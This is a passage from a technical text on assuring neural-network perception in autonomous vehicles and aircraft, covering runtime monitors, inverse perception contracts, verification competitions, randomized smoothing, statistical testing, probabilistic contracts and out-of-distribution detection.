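The drawback is small in the TaxiNet model, but only because the model is so simple. The aircraft starts from a known position and each command has exactly one result, so the monitor can compute the aircraft's position from the commands alone. The monitor's seven states correspond to the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach. If a gust of wind moved a real aircraft sideways, the monitor would be tracking the wrong position and could fail to flag a dangerous estimate. A model that included wind would have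 to allow for several possible positions, and its monitor would raise more alarms.

Even in the simple model, the chance that the monitor has raised an alarm tends to 1 as the journey gets longer, because each step is another opportunity for one. If each step had a 0.1% chance of an alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 63% after 1,000 steps and over 99.99% after 10,000. In a comparison of two versions of TaxiNet, the probability grew much more slowly for the more accurate one. Since some alarm is almost certain eventually, the useful figure for an operator is how long the aircraft can expect to taxi between alarms, and the fallback has to be one that the operator can accept.

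### Acting on the worst state that an estimate allows

A perception contract starts from the true state and gives the permitted estimates. A car on the road has the estimate and needs to know which true states could have produced it. An *inverse contract* gives that set. If M(x) is the set of estimates that the contract M permits in state x, then

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}.

Suppose tests in fog showed that the camera network can overestimate distance by up to 12 m but never underestimates it. An estimate of 31 m would then mean a true distance of 19 to 31 m. The original controller would not brake at 31 m, but one that assumed the worst case of 19 m would.

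In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) tried this on a real quadcopter that had to find and land on a small pad. The perception software was ordinary image-processing code, and they trained a neural network on 5,000 measurements to predict a region containing the pad's true position. The training penalised large regions, since a region covering the whole room would always contain the pad but would be useless. If the predicted region was too large, the quadcopter moved closer and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, while a version that treated every estimate as correct failed in nine of ten.

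Miao and colleagues apply an inverse contract to cruise control in simulations where the car has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. A neural network turns each estimate of the car's state into a set of states that the car might really be in. The software picks the riskiest of these, such as the one with the shortest gap, and the controller acts as if the car were in that state.

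They prove that this keeps the car safe if the set contains the true state and if any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition is reasonable for distance, because braking that is hard enough for a gap of 20 m is also hard enough for 30 m. It is less reasonable for lane position, where they measure risk by the distance from the lane's centre. Steering right helps a car at the left edge of the lane but takes a car at the right edge off the road. The method should still work if the set is too narrow to include both edges.

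The tests combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers, making 54 scenarios. When the controller received the true state, all 54 drives were safe. With the uncorrected estimates, only the nine drives under clear skies were safe. The correction restored safety in 33 of the other 45. On average, these 33 drives took 2.8% longer than the same drives with perfect perception. The nine drives under clear skies took about 2.6% longer, so the correction slows the car by about the same amount when it isn't needed.

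The other 12 drives failed the proof's first condition. Miao and colleagues found moments in the logs when the software chose the worst case from a predicted set that did not contain the true state. In separate tests, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

This explains why the guarantee did not apply to those drives, but it may not fully explain why they failed. With misses in almost 9% of cases, many of the successful drives probably contained some too. The choice of controller also made a large difference:

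| Steering method | Drives that failed without correction | Still failed with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 9 |
| Stanley | 15 | 3 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 0 |

All three controllers used the same perception software and the same correction. Some may have steered the car into states where the predictions were worse, or may have been less able to recover from a bad prediction. Changing the controller can sometimes do more for safety than improving the network.

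### Dependence on the sampled conditions

Deriving the contract from the rest of the system removes many unnecessary requirements on the network, but engineers still have to find out how large its errors are, and the result depends on the test conditions. Sun and colleagues kept the quadcopter, room and landing pad the same but changed one camera setting, which made the images arrive later than they had in training. The share of cases in which the true position lay outside the predicted region rose from 0.19% to 11.05%.

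Lighting has a similar effect on TaxiNet. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the test images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They used these results to calculate the chance that an aircraft that most likely started on the centre line would stray too far from it within 40 steps. In the worst case, this was 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. Pooling the images gave 31%, which is far off for both conditions.

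Watson and colleagues prefer such probabilities to contracts because an engineer can't use a contract to work out how safe the system is when the network fails to meet it. This advantage matters because none of the networks above conformed all the time. But their probabilities also come from sampled images, and would be just as wrong for an aircraft taxiing in fog if none of those images showed fog.

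Random samples also almost never include the small changes that an attacker would choose, but a contract can help testers look for them. Astorga and colleagues suggest an attack in which a program searches for an image that makes the network's estimate break the contract. This search would ignore the many images that change the estimate without affecting safety and concentrate on those that could send the car out of its lane.

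## Evidence before deployment that a network meets its contract

Suppose a supplier delivers the camera network with a contract, and the car maker wants evidence that the network meets it before any car goes on the road. The car maker can look for a mathematical proof, take a vote over noisy copies of each image, or run many random tests. The choice depends partly on how much of the network the supplier hands over.

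| Evidence | Access needed | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The complete network, with all its parameters | Every input in a stated set |
| Randomized smoothing | Answers to many queries | Every change to one input up to a calculated size |
| Random testing | Test runs, with the right answer for each | The failure rate in the conditions of the tests |

### Proving a bound by hand

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a requirement for every input in a given set. Most verifiers start from bounds on the input and calculate bounds on each layer's output in turn.

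Take a tiny network with one input, x, and two neurons. Each neuron replaces a negative value with 0, a step that many real networks use:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), estimate = 40 + a + b.

Here x could be the change in brightness from a reference photograph, for which the estimate is 40 m. An engineer wants to prove that the estimate stays within 1.5 m of 40 m for every x from −1 to 1.

Over that range, a and b each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two intervals puts the estimate between 40 and 42 m, which is too loose to prove the requirement. An estimate of 42 m would need a = 1 and b = 1, so x would have to be both 1 and −1. The calculation includes this impossible case because it treats a and b as independent, although both depend on x. In a deep network, the bounds get looser at every layer for the same reason.

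Splitting the problem into cases removes the slack, because within each case the network is a single linear formula that is easy to bound. If x is at least 0, then b is 0 and the estimate is 40 + x, which lies between 40 and 41 m. If x is at most 0, then a is 0 and the estimate is 40 − x, which lies in the same range. The two cases cover every x, so the requirement holds.

Each neuron that could be either zero or positive can double the number of cases to check, so 30 such neurons could produce more than a billion. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

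Good verifiers therefore tighten the bounds before they split. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, so a + b is at most 1. This gives the same limit of 41 m without splitting. In larger networks the straight-line bounds are rarely this tight, so the verifier still has to split, as the tool of Fukuda and colleagues does, until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

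### The 2026 competition

Tools for verifying neural networks compete in an annual competition. In the latest one, thirteen tools from eleven teams competed on 24 benchmarks in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A year earlier there were eight teams and 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

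The 2026 benchmarks contained 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the requirement in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

The 94% makes verification look easier than it is, because almost a third of the problems concern tiny sentence classifiers.

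| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Like the camera network, VGG-16 takes images with 150,528 values, and the winner proved all 18 requirements, though some of them allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are almost 2,000 times smaller and each pixel value could change by only 1/255, yet the winner left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved.

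One benchmark closely resembles the braking example. A generator turns a distance and four other numbers into an image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and its estimate must stay close to the original distance. The two best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems and found violations in 12. The benchmark's designers chose problems of varying difficulty to test the tools, so this isn't a typical failure rate. As with the image generator of Akinwande and colleagues, the results apply to a real camera only if the generated images match real ones.

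### The cost of provable robustness

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which local robustness has been proved. One group of problems in the competition came from networks trained to make such proofs easier. The table shows four of the six networks, with α,β-CROWN allowed 1,000 seconds per image.

| Test images and network | ε | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer in time |
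|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, wider | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At ε = 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench classifies 73.7% of the images correctly under attack, about twice the certified 35.5%. That network may be robust on most of those images, but nobody has proved it. An engineer who wants proofs has to accept a network with 57% accuracy on unaltered images instead of 94%.

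Proofs also take a lot of computing. Across all six networks and 60,000 images, the verifier returned no result for 2,994 images. It spent 1,000 seconds on each, or about 35 days of computing in total.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is *sound* if everything it proves is true. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One new tool gave 955 such answers, largely because of a late bug in how it reported counterexamples, while the winner gave one. These totals include both false alarms and false proofs, and false proofs are much more dangerous for a car.

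False proofs are also harder to catch. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so a claimed proof stands unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the winner claimed 123, and ACT received full marks. Yet on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, ACT solved only 49 problems and the winner solved 160. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the designers of the vision-transformer benchmark had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools.

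Another benchmark contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss, and the winner's only wrong answer was on this benchmark. It would be better for each verifier to output a proof that a simple program can check, which Ladner and colleagues list as a long-term goal.

### Rounding on the car's computer

Most proofs are about a network that calculates with exact numbers, but the car's computer rounds after every step. In single precision, a common number format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because the format can't store 2²⁴ + 1, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives the correct answer, 1. Processors that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same image.

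This caused trouble in the competition when a counterexample barely broke a requirement. Under the 2026 rules, a tool still earns points for a counterexample that fails the exact check but passes with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output. However, such a counterexample doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers to the same problem and both receive full marks.

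Szász and colleagues show that someone can exploit rounding deliberately. They built networks that detect the number format or the order of the additions and change their behaviour accordingly. A sum like the one above can trigger the change, since it comes to 0 on one computer and 1 on another. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound what these networks did once deployed.

An honest developer has no reason to build such a switch. An engineer can allow for ordinary rounding errors by proving a limit of 1.99 m when the contract requires 2 m. That margin doesn't protect a car maker from a dishonest supplier, because the hidden behaviour can differ from the proved behaviour by any amount. Fixed-point arithmetic may avoid this problem, since engineers can put a firm limit on its rounding errors.

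### Voting over noisy copies

If the supplier keeps the parameters secret, the car maker can still use *randomized smoothing*. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value of an image, runs the network on the result, repeats this many times, and outputs the most common label. The guarantee applies to this vote and not to the original network, so the car would have to use the vote when driving.

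Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, state the guarantee, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. If the winning label has probability p above one half, no change with a Euclidean length below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius R is about 1.16.

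The proof is based on the worst possible network. Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, 1% of which initially lies in the region where the network gives a wrong label. In the worst case, that region has a flat boundary 2.33σ from the cloud's centre, and the change moves the cloud straight towards it. A change of length 0.5 then raises the share of wrong labels to 9%, a change of length 1 to 37%, and a change of length 1.16 to 50%, where the vote could flip. Every other network that starts at 1% does at least as well, so the engineer doesn't need to know the network's internals.

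The camera network outputs a distance estimate, but braking depends only on whether that estimate is at most 30 m. The car could therefore decide whether to brake by taking a vote.

Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74, which is outside a radius of 1.16. Covering all such changes with σ = 0.5 would require the winning label to have a probability p of about 0.99975. For the camera network's larger images, the same change has length 12.2. Covering it with p = 0.99 would require σ to be about 5.2, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and noise that strong would obscure the image.

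The engineer also has to estimate p from a limited number of queries. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 99.93% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.6. More queries would allow a larger radius, but the certificate always has a small chance of being wrong. In a car that takes ten images a second, even a simple vote with 100 copies and no certificate would mean running the network 1,000 times a second.

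### What smoothing achieves

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. Sun, Mao and Vechev find that no single noise level σ works well for both small and large radii. Their method uses a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. Both networks' votes have to be stable, so the final radius is the smaller of their two radii, and the chances of a wrong certificate add up. On CIFAR-10, the method improved certified accuracy over earlier methods that adapt σ to each image, by a relative 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 15.7% at radius 1. It needs about 60% more computation than smoothing with a single σ.

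Recent absolute figures vary with the dataset and the distance measure. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a certified accuracy of 92.0% on handwritten digits at a Euclidean radius of 1.25, up from 89.8% for the best earlier method. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) measures a change by adding up the changes to all the values. The table shows its results on CIFAR-10.

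| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method, network trained without noise | 12.8% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Best earlier method, network trained with noise | 69.8% | 50.3% | 29.2% |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | 84.3% | 80.2% | 76.1% |

A radius of 3.0 would allow 765 of the 3,072 values to change by one step of 1/255. The new method gets its results from a simplified linear model of the network around each image, so it needs more than query access to the network. Its guarantee seems to depend on how closely the simplified model matches the real network.

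The top row of the table shows that smoothing does almost nothing for a network that wasn't trained to handle noise, since guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time. That is a risk for anyone who buys a finished network, but the car maker can put a separate program in front of the network to remove most of the noise before each query. This works even if the network's internals are secret, and it is now a common way to apply smoothing.

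### Counting failures in random tests

Random testing requires even less access, because the tester only has to run the component on randomly chosen cases and compare its outputs with the right answers. For the camera network, this means recording the true distance with another instrument, such as an accurate laser.

If a network's failure rate is q, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 3/n, this chance is about 5%. So if the network passes all n tests, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. With 3,000 tests, that limit is 0.1%. For 99.9% confidence, the limit is about 6.9/n.

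A limit of 0.1% per image isn't much use for a car. At ten images a second, the network makes 36,000 estimates an hour, so it could meet the limit and still make 36 bad estimates every hour. To show that it makes fewer than one bad estimate in 10,000 hours, the tester would need more than a billion independent images without a bad estimate. Ten images of the same van taken within a second are far from independent, so the test drives would have to last much longer than it takes to record a billion images.

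### Contracts that hold with a probability

When tests show some failures or can't rule them out, an engineer can still use a *probabilistic contract*. Vin and colleagues define the probability that a contract holds as the probability that a run drawn at random from a stated distribution satisfies it.

The probability that a component satisfies its contract can be misleading, because a run that breaks the assumption counts as satisfying the contract. If 90% of runs break the assumption and the component fails in half of the others, the contract still holds with probability 95%. A supplier who quotes this probability should also report how often the assumption held.

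Suppose the camera network's contract holds with probability p₁ and the brakes' contract with probability p₂. The chance that at least one of them fails is at most (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂), so both hold with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

With 98% for the camera and 99% for the brakes, the combined guarantee is 97%. The rule doesn't require the failures to be independent, which matters because rain can affect both the camera and the brakes. If they were independent, the result would be 97.02%, only 0.02 percentage points higher. The rule becomes weak with many components. Twenty contracts at 99% each give only 80%, and a hundred give no guarantee.

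Both probabilities must refer to the same distribution of runs. A figure for the camera in summer can't be combined with a figure for the brakes on ice. Test results also come with a confidence level. If the engineers have 99.9% confidence in each figure and collected the evidence independently, they can have about 99.8% confidence (0.999 × 0.999) that both are correct.

### Mixed evidence for an emergency brake

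Vin and colleagues apply these rules to their braking system, which uses a radar, a laser and a camera. The car must always stay more than 5 m from the vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 5.4 m/s. Their tool, ScenicProver, combines several kinds of evidence.

| Contract | Evidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Controller brakes fully when the measured distance is too short | Proof | 100% |
| Full braking slows the car by a set amount | Assumed, as if from separate tests | At least 99% |
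| Distance is accurate to 0.1 m, wide vehicle and no rain or snow | Proof from assumed supplier guarantees | 100% |
| Distance is accurate to 0.1 m, all other conditions | 8 hours of simulation | At least 93.34% |

The supplier guarantees cover about a third of the scenes. ScenicProver counts these as passes and simulates only the rest. Across all conditions, the distance is accurate with probability at least 95.59%. Adding the 99% for the brakes and subtracting 100% gives at least 94.59% for the whole system, at 99.8% confidence.

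The comparison analysis reached 91.55% in the same time. It also used the proof for the controller and the assumed 99% for the brakes, although Vin and colleagues describe it as testing the system as a single block. It differed only in simulating the perception system in all conditions instead of using the supplier guarantees.

The two analyses give inconsistent results. In the comparison, perception failed in 220 of 3,594 simulated drives across all conditions, or 6.1%. In the ScenicProver analysis, it failed in 197 of 3,643 drives in the difficult conditions alone, or 5.4%. If perception never fails in the easy conditions, the rate across all conditions should be about 3.6%. With this many drives, the difference between 3.6% and 6.1% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

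One possible explanation is that the simulated radar and laser sometimes broke their suppliers' guarantees. The comparison would have counted those drives as failures, while ScenicProver counted them as passes without running them. This mismatch accounts for about 2.5 points of the method's apparent gain of 3 percentage points, and the larger sample for only about 0.5. The mismatch also casts doubt on the claim that 15 minutes with ScenicProver beat 8 hours of ordinary testing. Checking the supplier guarantees by simulating a few hundred drives in the easy conditions would take little computation.

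A second example, a drone that flies along a wall, shows the benefit more clearly. Ordinary testing completed 1,752 flights in 8 hours without a failure, which gives a success probability of at least 99.61% at 99.9% confidence. With ScenicProver, 1,738 simulated flights and 1,980 flights covered by proofs and supplier guarantees raised this lower bound to 99.81%. The upper bound on the failure rate halved because the number of passes doubled. Vin and colleagues had an AI coding assistant write these proofs in a few minutes, whereas they spent a long time writing the proofs for the car by hand. A proof checker verified both sets, so their reliability depends little on who wrote them.

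Both examples use simulated sensors and assumed guarantees, so the probabilities don't describe a real car or drone. The examples show how an engineer could combine real evidence if it were available.

### Moving to a new place

A failure rate measured in a dry region may not hold for cars sold in a rainy one. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure how far a guarantee still applies.

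Engineers record drives in the original region. For each true state of the car, they calculate a range for the probability of each estimate the network could make. For example, when the vehicle ahead is 20 m away, the network might place it beyond 30 m in 1% to 3% of images. A program then finds β, the highest chance of an unsafe drive that these ranges allow.

Next, the engineers record drives in the new region and use them to calculate the probability that the error rates there fall within the original ranges. If this probability is at least 1 − γ, the new guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the chance of a safe drive in the new region is at least 1 − β. With β = 2% and γ = 10%, the engineers would be 90% sure that at least 98% of drives there are safe.

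This is more honest than applying the old figure unchanged, but it needs new drives with known true states for each region, and the result depends on what the engineers assumed about the error rates before they saw the new data. If rain clearly raises the error rates above the original ranges, γ approaches 100% and the old guarantee is useless. Peper and colleagues tested the method on a made-up navigation task and a simulated car that has to climb a hill, both much simpler than driving on a road.

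### Attackers and unfamiliar images

The neighbourhood that a proof of local robustness covers can be extremely small. The winner of one competition solved 99 of the 100 problems in a benchmark on camera movement, but the benchmark's requirements cover movements of only around a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a camera shakes on a moving car.

Random tests cover new images from the same source, but a network can pass nearly all of these tests and still fail on every image that an attacker alters. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench does this.

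Engineers can partly cover both gaps by trying to prove local robustness for a random sample of images. The standard CIFAR-10 network in the table above had a certified accuracy of 66.0% on 10,000 test images at ε = 2/255. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, the certified accuracy on all images from the same source is at least 64.8%. So for about two in three new images, the network gives the right label and no attacker who stays within ε can change it. The other third have no such guarantee, and the 64.8% bound applies only to images from that source.

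Randomized smoothing can also provide a certificate for each new image while the car is driving, if the computer is fast enough. Computing the certificate doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it can be done even in fog. The certificate shows only that small changes to the image won't alter the vote. If fog makes the network overestimate the distance to a vehicle in nearly every noisy copy, the car gets a wrong answer with a large certified radius. To avoid relying on that answer, the car has to detect that the image is unlike those in the tests.

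## Detecting inputs that fall outside the assumption

Out-of-distribution detection is the usual way to look for images that fall outside the contract's assumption. A program gives each image x a score S(x), which should be higher the less the image resembles the training data, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold τ. An alarm means that the assumption may not hold for that image, so the system shouldn't rely on the contract's guarantee. Below, an *ordinary* image comes from the same source as the training images, and an *outside* image comes from a different one.

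### How the scores work

Researchers designed most of the scores for classifiers. A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The simplest score, S(x) = 1 − max pₖ, uses the highest of these probabilities, which is expected to be lower when the input is unfamiliar. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as still highly competitive.

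The *energy* score uses the overall size of the logits:

S(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose one image produces the logits 10, 5 and 5, and another produces 5, 0 and 0. The highest probability is 98.7% for both, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. The energy scores are −10.0 and −5.0, so the second image looks less familiar.

Other scores use the network's *features*, the list of numbers e(x) that it computes just before the last layer. The *Mahalanobis* score measures how far these are from the nearest class average in the training data:

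S(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average of the features for class c, and Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If two features vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 10, a difference of 5 adds 25 to the score in the first feature and 0.25 in the second. The formula assumes that every class forms a cloud of about the same shape, which may not be true in a deep network, as Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) note in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. The *nearest-neighbour* score avoids this assumption. It is the distance from e(x) to the features of the closest training images, so the monitor has to store the features of many training images and search them for each new image.

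| Score | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|
| Highest class probability | The network's class probabilities |
| Energy | The logits |
| Mahalanobis | The features, and their averages and variation in the training data |
| Nearest neighbour | The features, and stored features of training images |
| Reconstruction error | Only the image, and a second network trained on ordinary images |

The camera network outputs a distance, so it has no class probabilities or logits. A feature score could work, with one overall average in place of the class averages, but only if the supplier gives access to the features. Without that access, the car maker can train a second network to detect outside images. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* uses an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder is trained only on ordinary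 images, so it should reconstruct outside images badly. The score is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction.

### What a conformal p-value promises

A reconstruction error of 40 means nothing by itself. *Conformal anomaly detection* turns any score into a p-value by comparing it with the scores of n ordinary images that the developers kept out of training:

p = (1 + the number of those images with a score at least as high) / (n + 1).

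If 9 of 999 such images score at least as high as the new one, p is 10/1,000, or 1%. (Koutsoukos leaves out both added ones, which makes little difference when n is large.)

Suppose the new image is *exchangeable* with the others, meaning that all orders of the n + 1 images are equally likely. Then its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so an engineer who raises an alarm whenever p is at most 5% gets a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however well or badly the score detects unusual images.

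The guarantee covers only false alarms. A random score would also satisfy it, flagging 5% of ordinary images and 5% of images outside the assumption. The guarantee also no longer holds when the ordinary images change. A detector calibrated in summer may flag far more than 5% of frames in winter, even if the network still performs well on them.

### Benchmark results for near and far images

Researchers often compare detectors by *AUROC*, the probability that a random outside image scores higher than a random ordinary one. Suppose three outside images score 3, 5 and 8, and three ordinary images score 1, 2 and 4. The outside image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 89%, compared with 50% for guessing.

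AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a detector running in a car has to use one. A second measure, FPR95, is the false-alarm rate when τ is low enough to catch 95% of the outside images. Some papers, including the one by Li and colleagues, use the same name for a miss rate, the share of outside images that pass when the detector accepts 95% of ordinary ones.

The standard benchmark is OpenOOD. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) explains that OpenOOD's *near* images show new classes that resemble the known ones, while its *far* images differ substantially in content or style. The table gives results from Yahiaoui and colleagues for the widely used network ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet. SCALE, a more recent method, rescales the network's internal values before computing the energy.

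| Score | AUROC, far | AUROC, near | False alarms at 95% detection, far | False alarms at 95% detection, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 85% | 76% | 51% | 66% |
| Energy | 89% | 76% | 38% | 69% |
| Mahalanobis | 74% | 55% | 63% | 85% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90% | 71% | 34% | 71% |
| SCALE | 97% | 81% | 17% | 60% |

Despite its AUROC of 89%, the energy score flags 38% of ordinary images when its threshold is set to catch 95% of far out-of-distribution images. At the same detection rate for near out-of-distribution images, even SCALE flags 60% of ordinary images.

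The ranking of detectors also depends on the network. On a vision transformer, the Mahalanobis score rises to 93% for far images and 79% for near ones, while energy falls to 79% and 62%. For far images, ASH, a method related to SCALE, drops from 96% to 52%, barely better than guessing. A car maker therefore can't choose a detector from results on someone else's network.

Newer kinds of model still detect far inputs better than near ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a model that compares images with written descriptions. Its AUROC is 96.7% on a far set of texture photographs and 84.2% on one of the near sets.

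Mistakes in a benchmark can distort a detector's results. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces one detector's poor results on near inputs to a single class. The benchmark counted this class as outside the assumption, but the data used to fit the detector included examples of it, so the detector had learned to accept inputs it was supposed to flag.

A bigger problem for the car is that OpenOOD's near and far sets mostly test for new kinds of object. Fog and a greasy lens change how a familiar vehicle looks, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a detector would notice them. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook, stresses that the outside data should represent what the model could meet in the real world. It suggests leaving some classes out of training and using them as outside data. The developers of the camera network could do the same with weather by training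 it on dry days and testing the detector on rain. They would then know how well it detects rain, but not smoke.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 falls outside the assumption, and a detector flags 95% of those frames and 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 frames, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 that fall outside the assumption and wrongly flags 4,995 of the other 99,900. Only about 2% of its 5,090 alarms are correct.

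A camera that takes 30 frames a second would cause about 1.5 false alarms every second. With SCALE's false-alarm rate of 60% for near images, it would cause about 18 a second, and only about one alarm in 600 would be correct.

Among the frames that the detector accepts, only about 1 in 19,000 falls outside the assumption, compared with 1 in 1,000 before filtering. But the detector rejects frames so often that the car would brake or hand over control every second, which would make it unusable.

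The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct, and to about 1 in 108,000 frames for one false alarm an hour. A conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of ordinary images used to set the threshold, so the developers would need at least about 108,000 such images to meet the hourly target. Lowering the false-alarm rate also means raising τ, which lets more outside frames through.

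### Averaging over time

A monitor can wait for several flagged frames before it raises an alarm. If frames were independent, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would have about a 1 in 3.2 million chance of flagging any given five ordinary frames in a row. At 30 frames a second, that would happen about once every 30 hours. The fifth frame arrives 0.13 s after the first, and a car travelling at 15 m/s covers only 2 m in that time.

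But consecutive frames are not independent. If a low sun makes one frame look strange, it will probably do the same to the next fifty, so waiting for five frames won't filter it out. A monitor could wait longer than such disturbances usually last, but at 15 m/s the car covers 30 m in two seconds. In the braking example it stopped with about 9 m to spare, and a delay of 0.6 s would use that up. Averaging therefore works better for fog that thickens over a minute than for an unfamiliar vehicle that appears around a bend.

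Koutsoukos combines p-values over time in a simulated braking system much like the one in the example. The car approaches a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h and processes 20 images a second. The training images contain rain of up to 20 on a scale of 100, so heavier rain falls outside the assumption.

The method keeps a running total that starts at 1. For a fixed number b between 0 and 1, each new p-value multiplies the total by

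b × p^(b − 1).

With b = 0.5, a p-value of 1% multiplies the total by 5, a p-value of 25% leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 100% halves it. Five p-values of 1% in a row would raise the total from 1 to 3,125. If the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is exactly 1, and the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Koutsoukos averages the total over all values of b to avoid choosing one.

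This total would keep growing even in ordinary driving, because successive frames are related. Koutsoukos therefore computes it over only the last few frames and assumes these differ mainly by random noise. This lets the monitor keep running, but the 1% bound no longer applies, and engineers have to find a threshold by trial and error on recorded drives.

Another version avoids waiting for more frames. The autoencoder produces many slightly different reconstructions of one image, and each gets its own p-value. However, these p-values are not independent evidence, because they will all be small if an ordinary image is hard to reconstruct.

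This version therefore adds a second safeguard that tracks the total across frames. The monitor adds each frame's total to a running sum and subtracts a constant, never letting the sum fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. If the constant is 2, the threshold is 50 and heavy rain raises the total to 12, the sum grows by 10 per frame. Starting from zero, it passes the threshold after six frames, or 0.3 s, in which the car covers about 8 m.

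### Whether a detector can work for every outside source

Developers of a detector usually have only ordinary images, while outside images could be almost anything. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 paper on when detection is possible under these conditions. It considers collections of cases, each with its own source of ordinary images and its own source of outside images. Detection is *learnable* for a collection if some algorithm gets close to the best possible result in every case as the number of ordinary training images grows.

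Detecting outside images is provably not learnable in general if they can overlap with ordinary images. Suppose, for example, that half of all ordinary images are bright and half are dim. If every outside image is bright, the best detector gives bright images the higher score and reaches an AUROC of 75%. If every outside image is dim, the same detector gets 25%. The training images are identical in both cases, so developers cannot determine from them which detector to build, however many they have.

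Detection can remain impossible even if no image could come from both sources. Fang and colleagues prove that, for detectors made from fully connected networks, detection is learnable in this setting exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^362,500 possible images of the size the camera network takes, so the guarantee is unlikely to help with any training set developers could collect.

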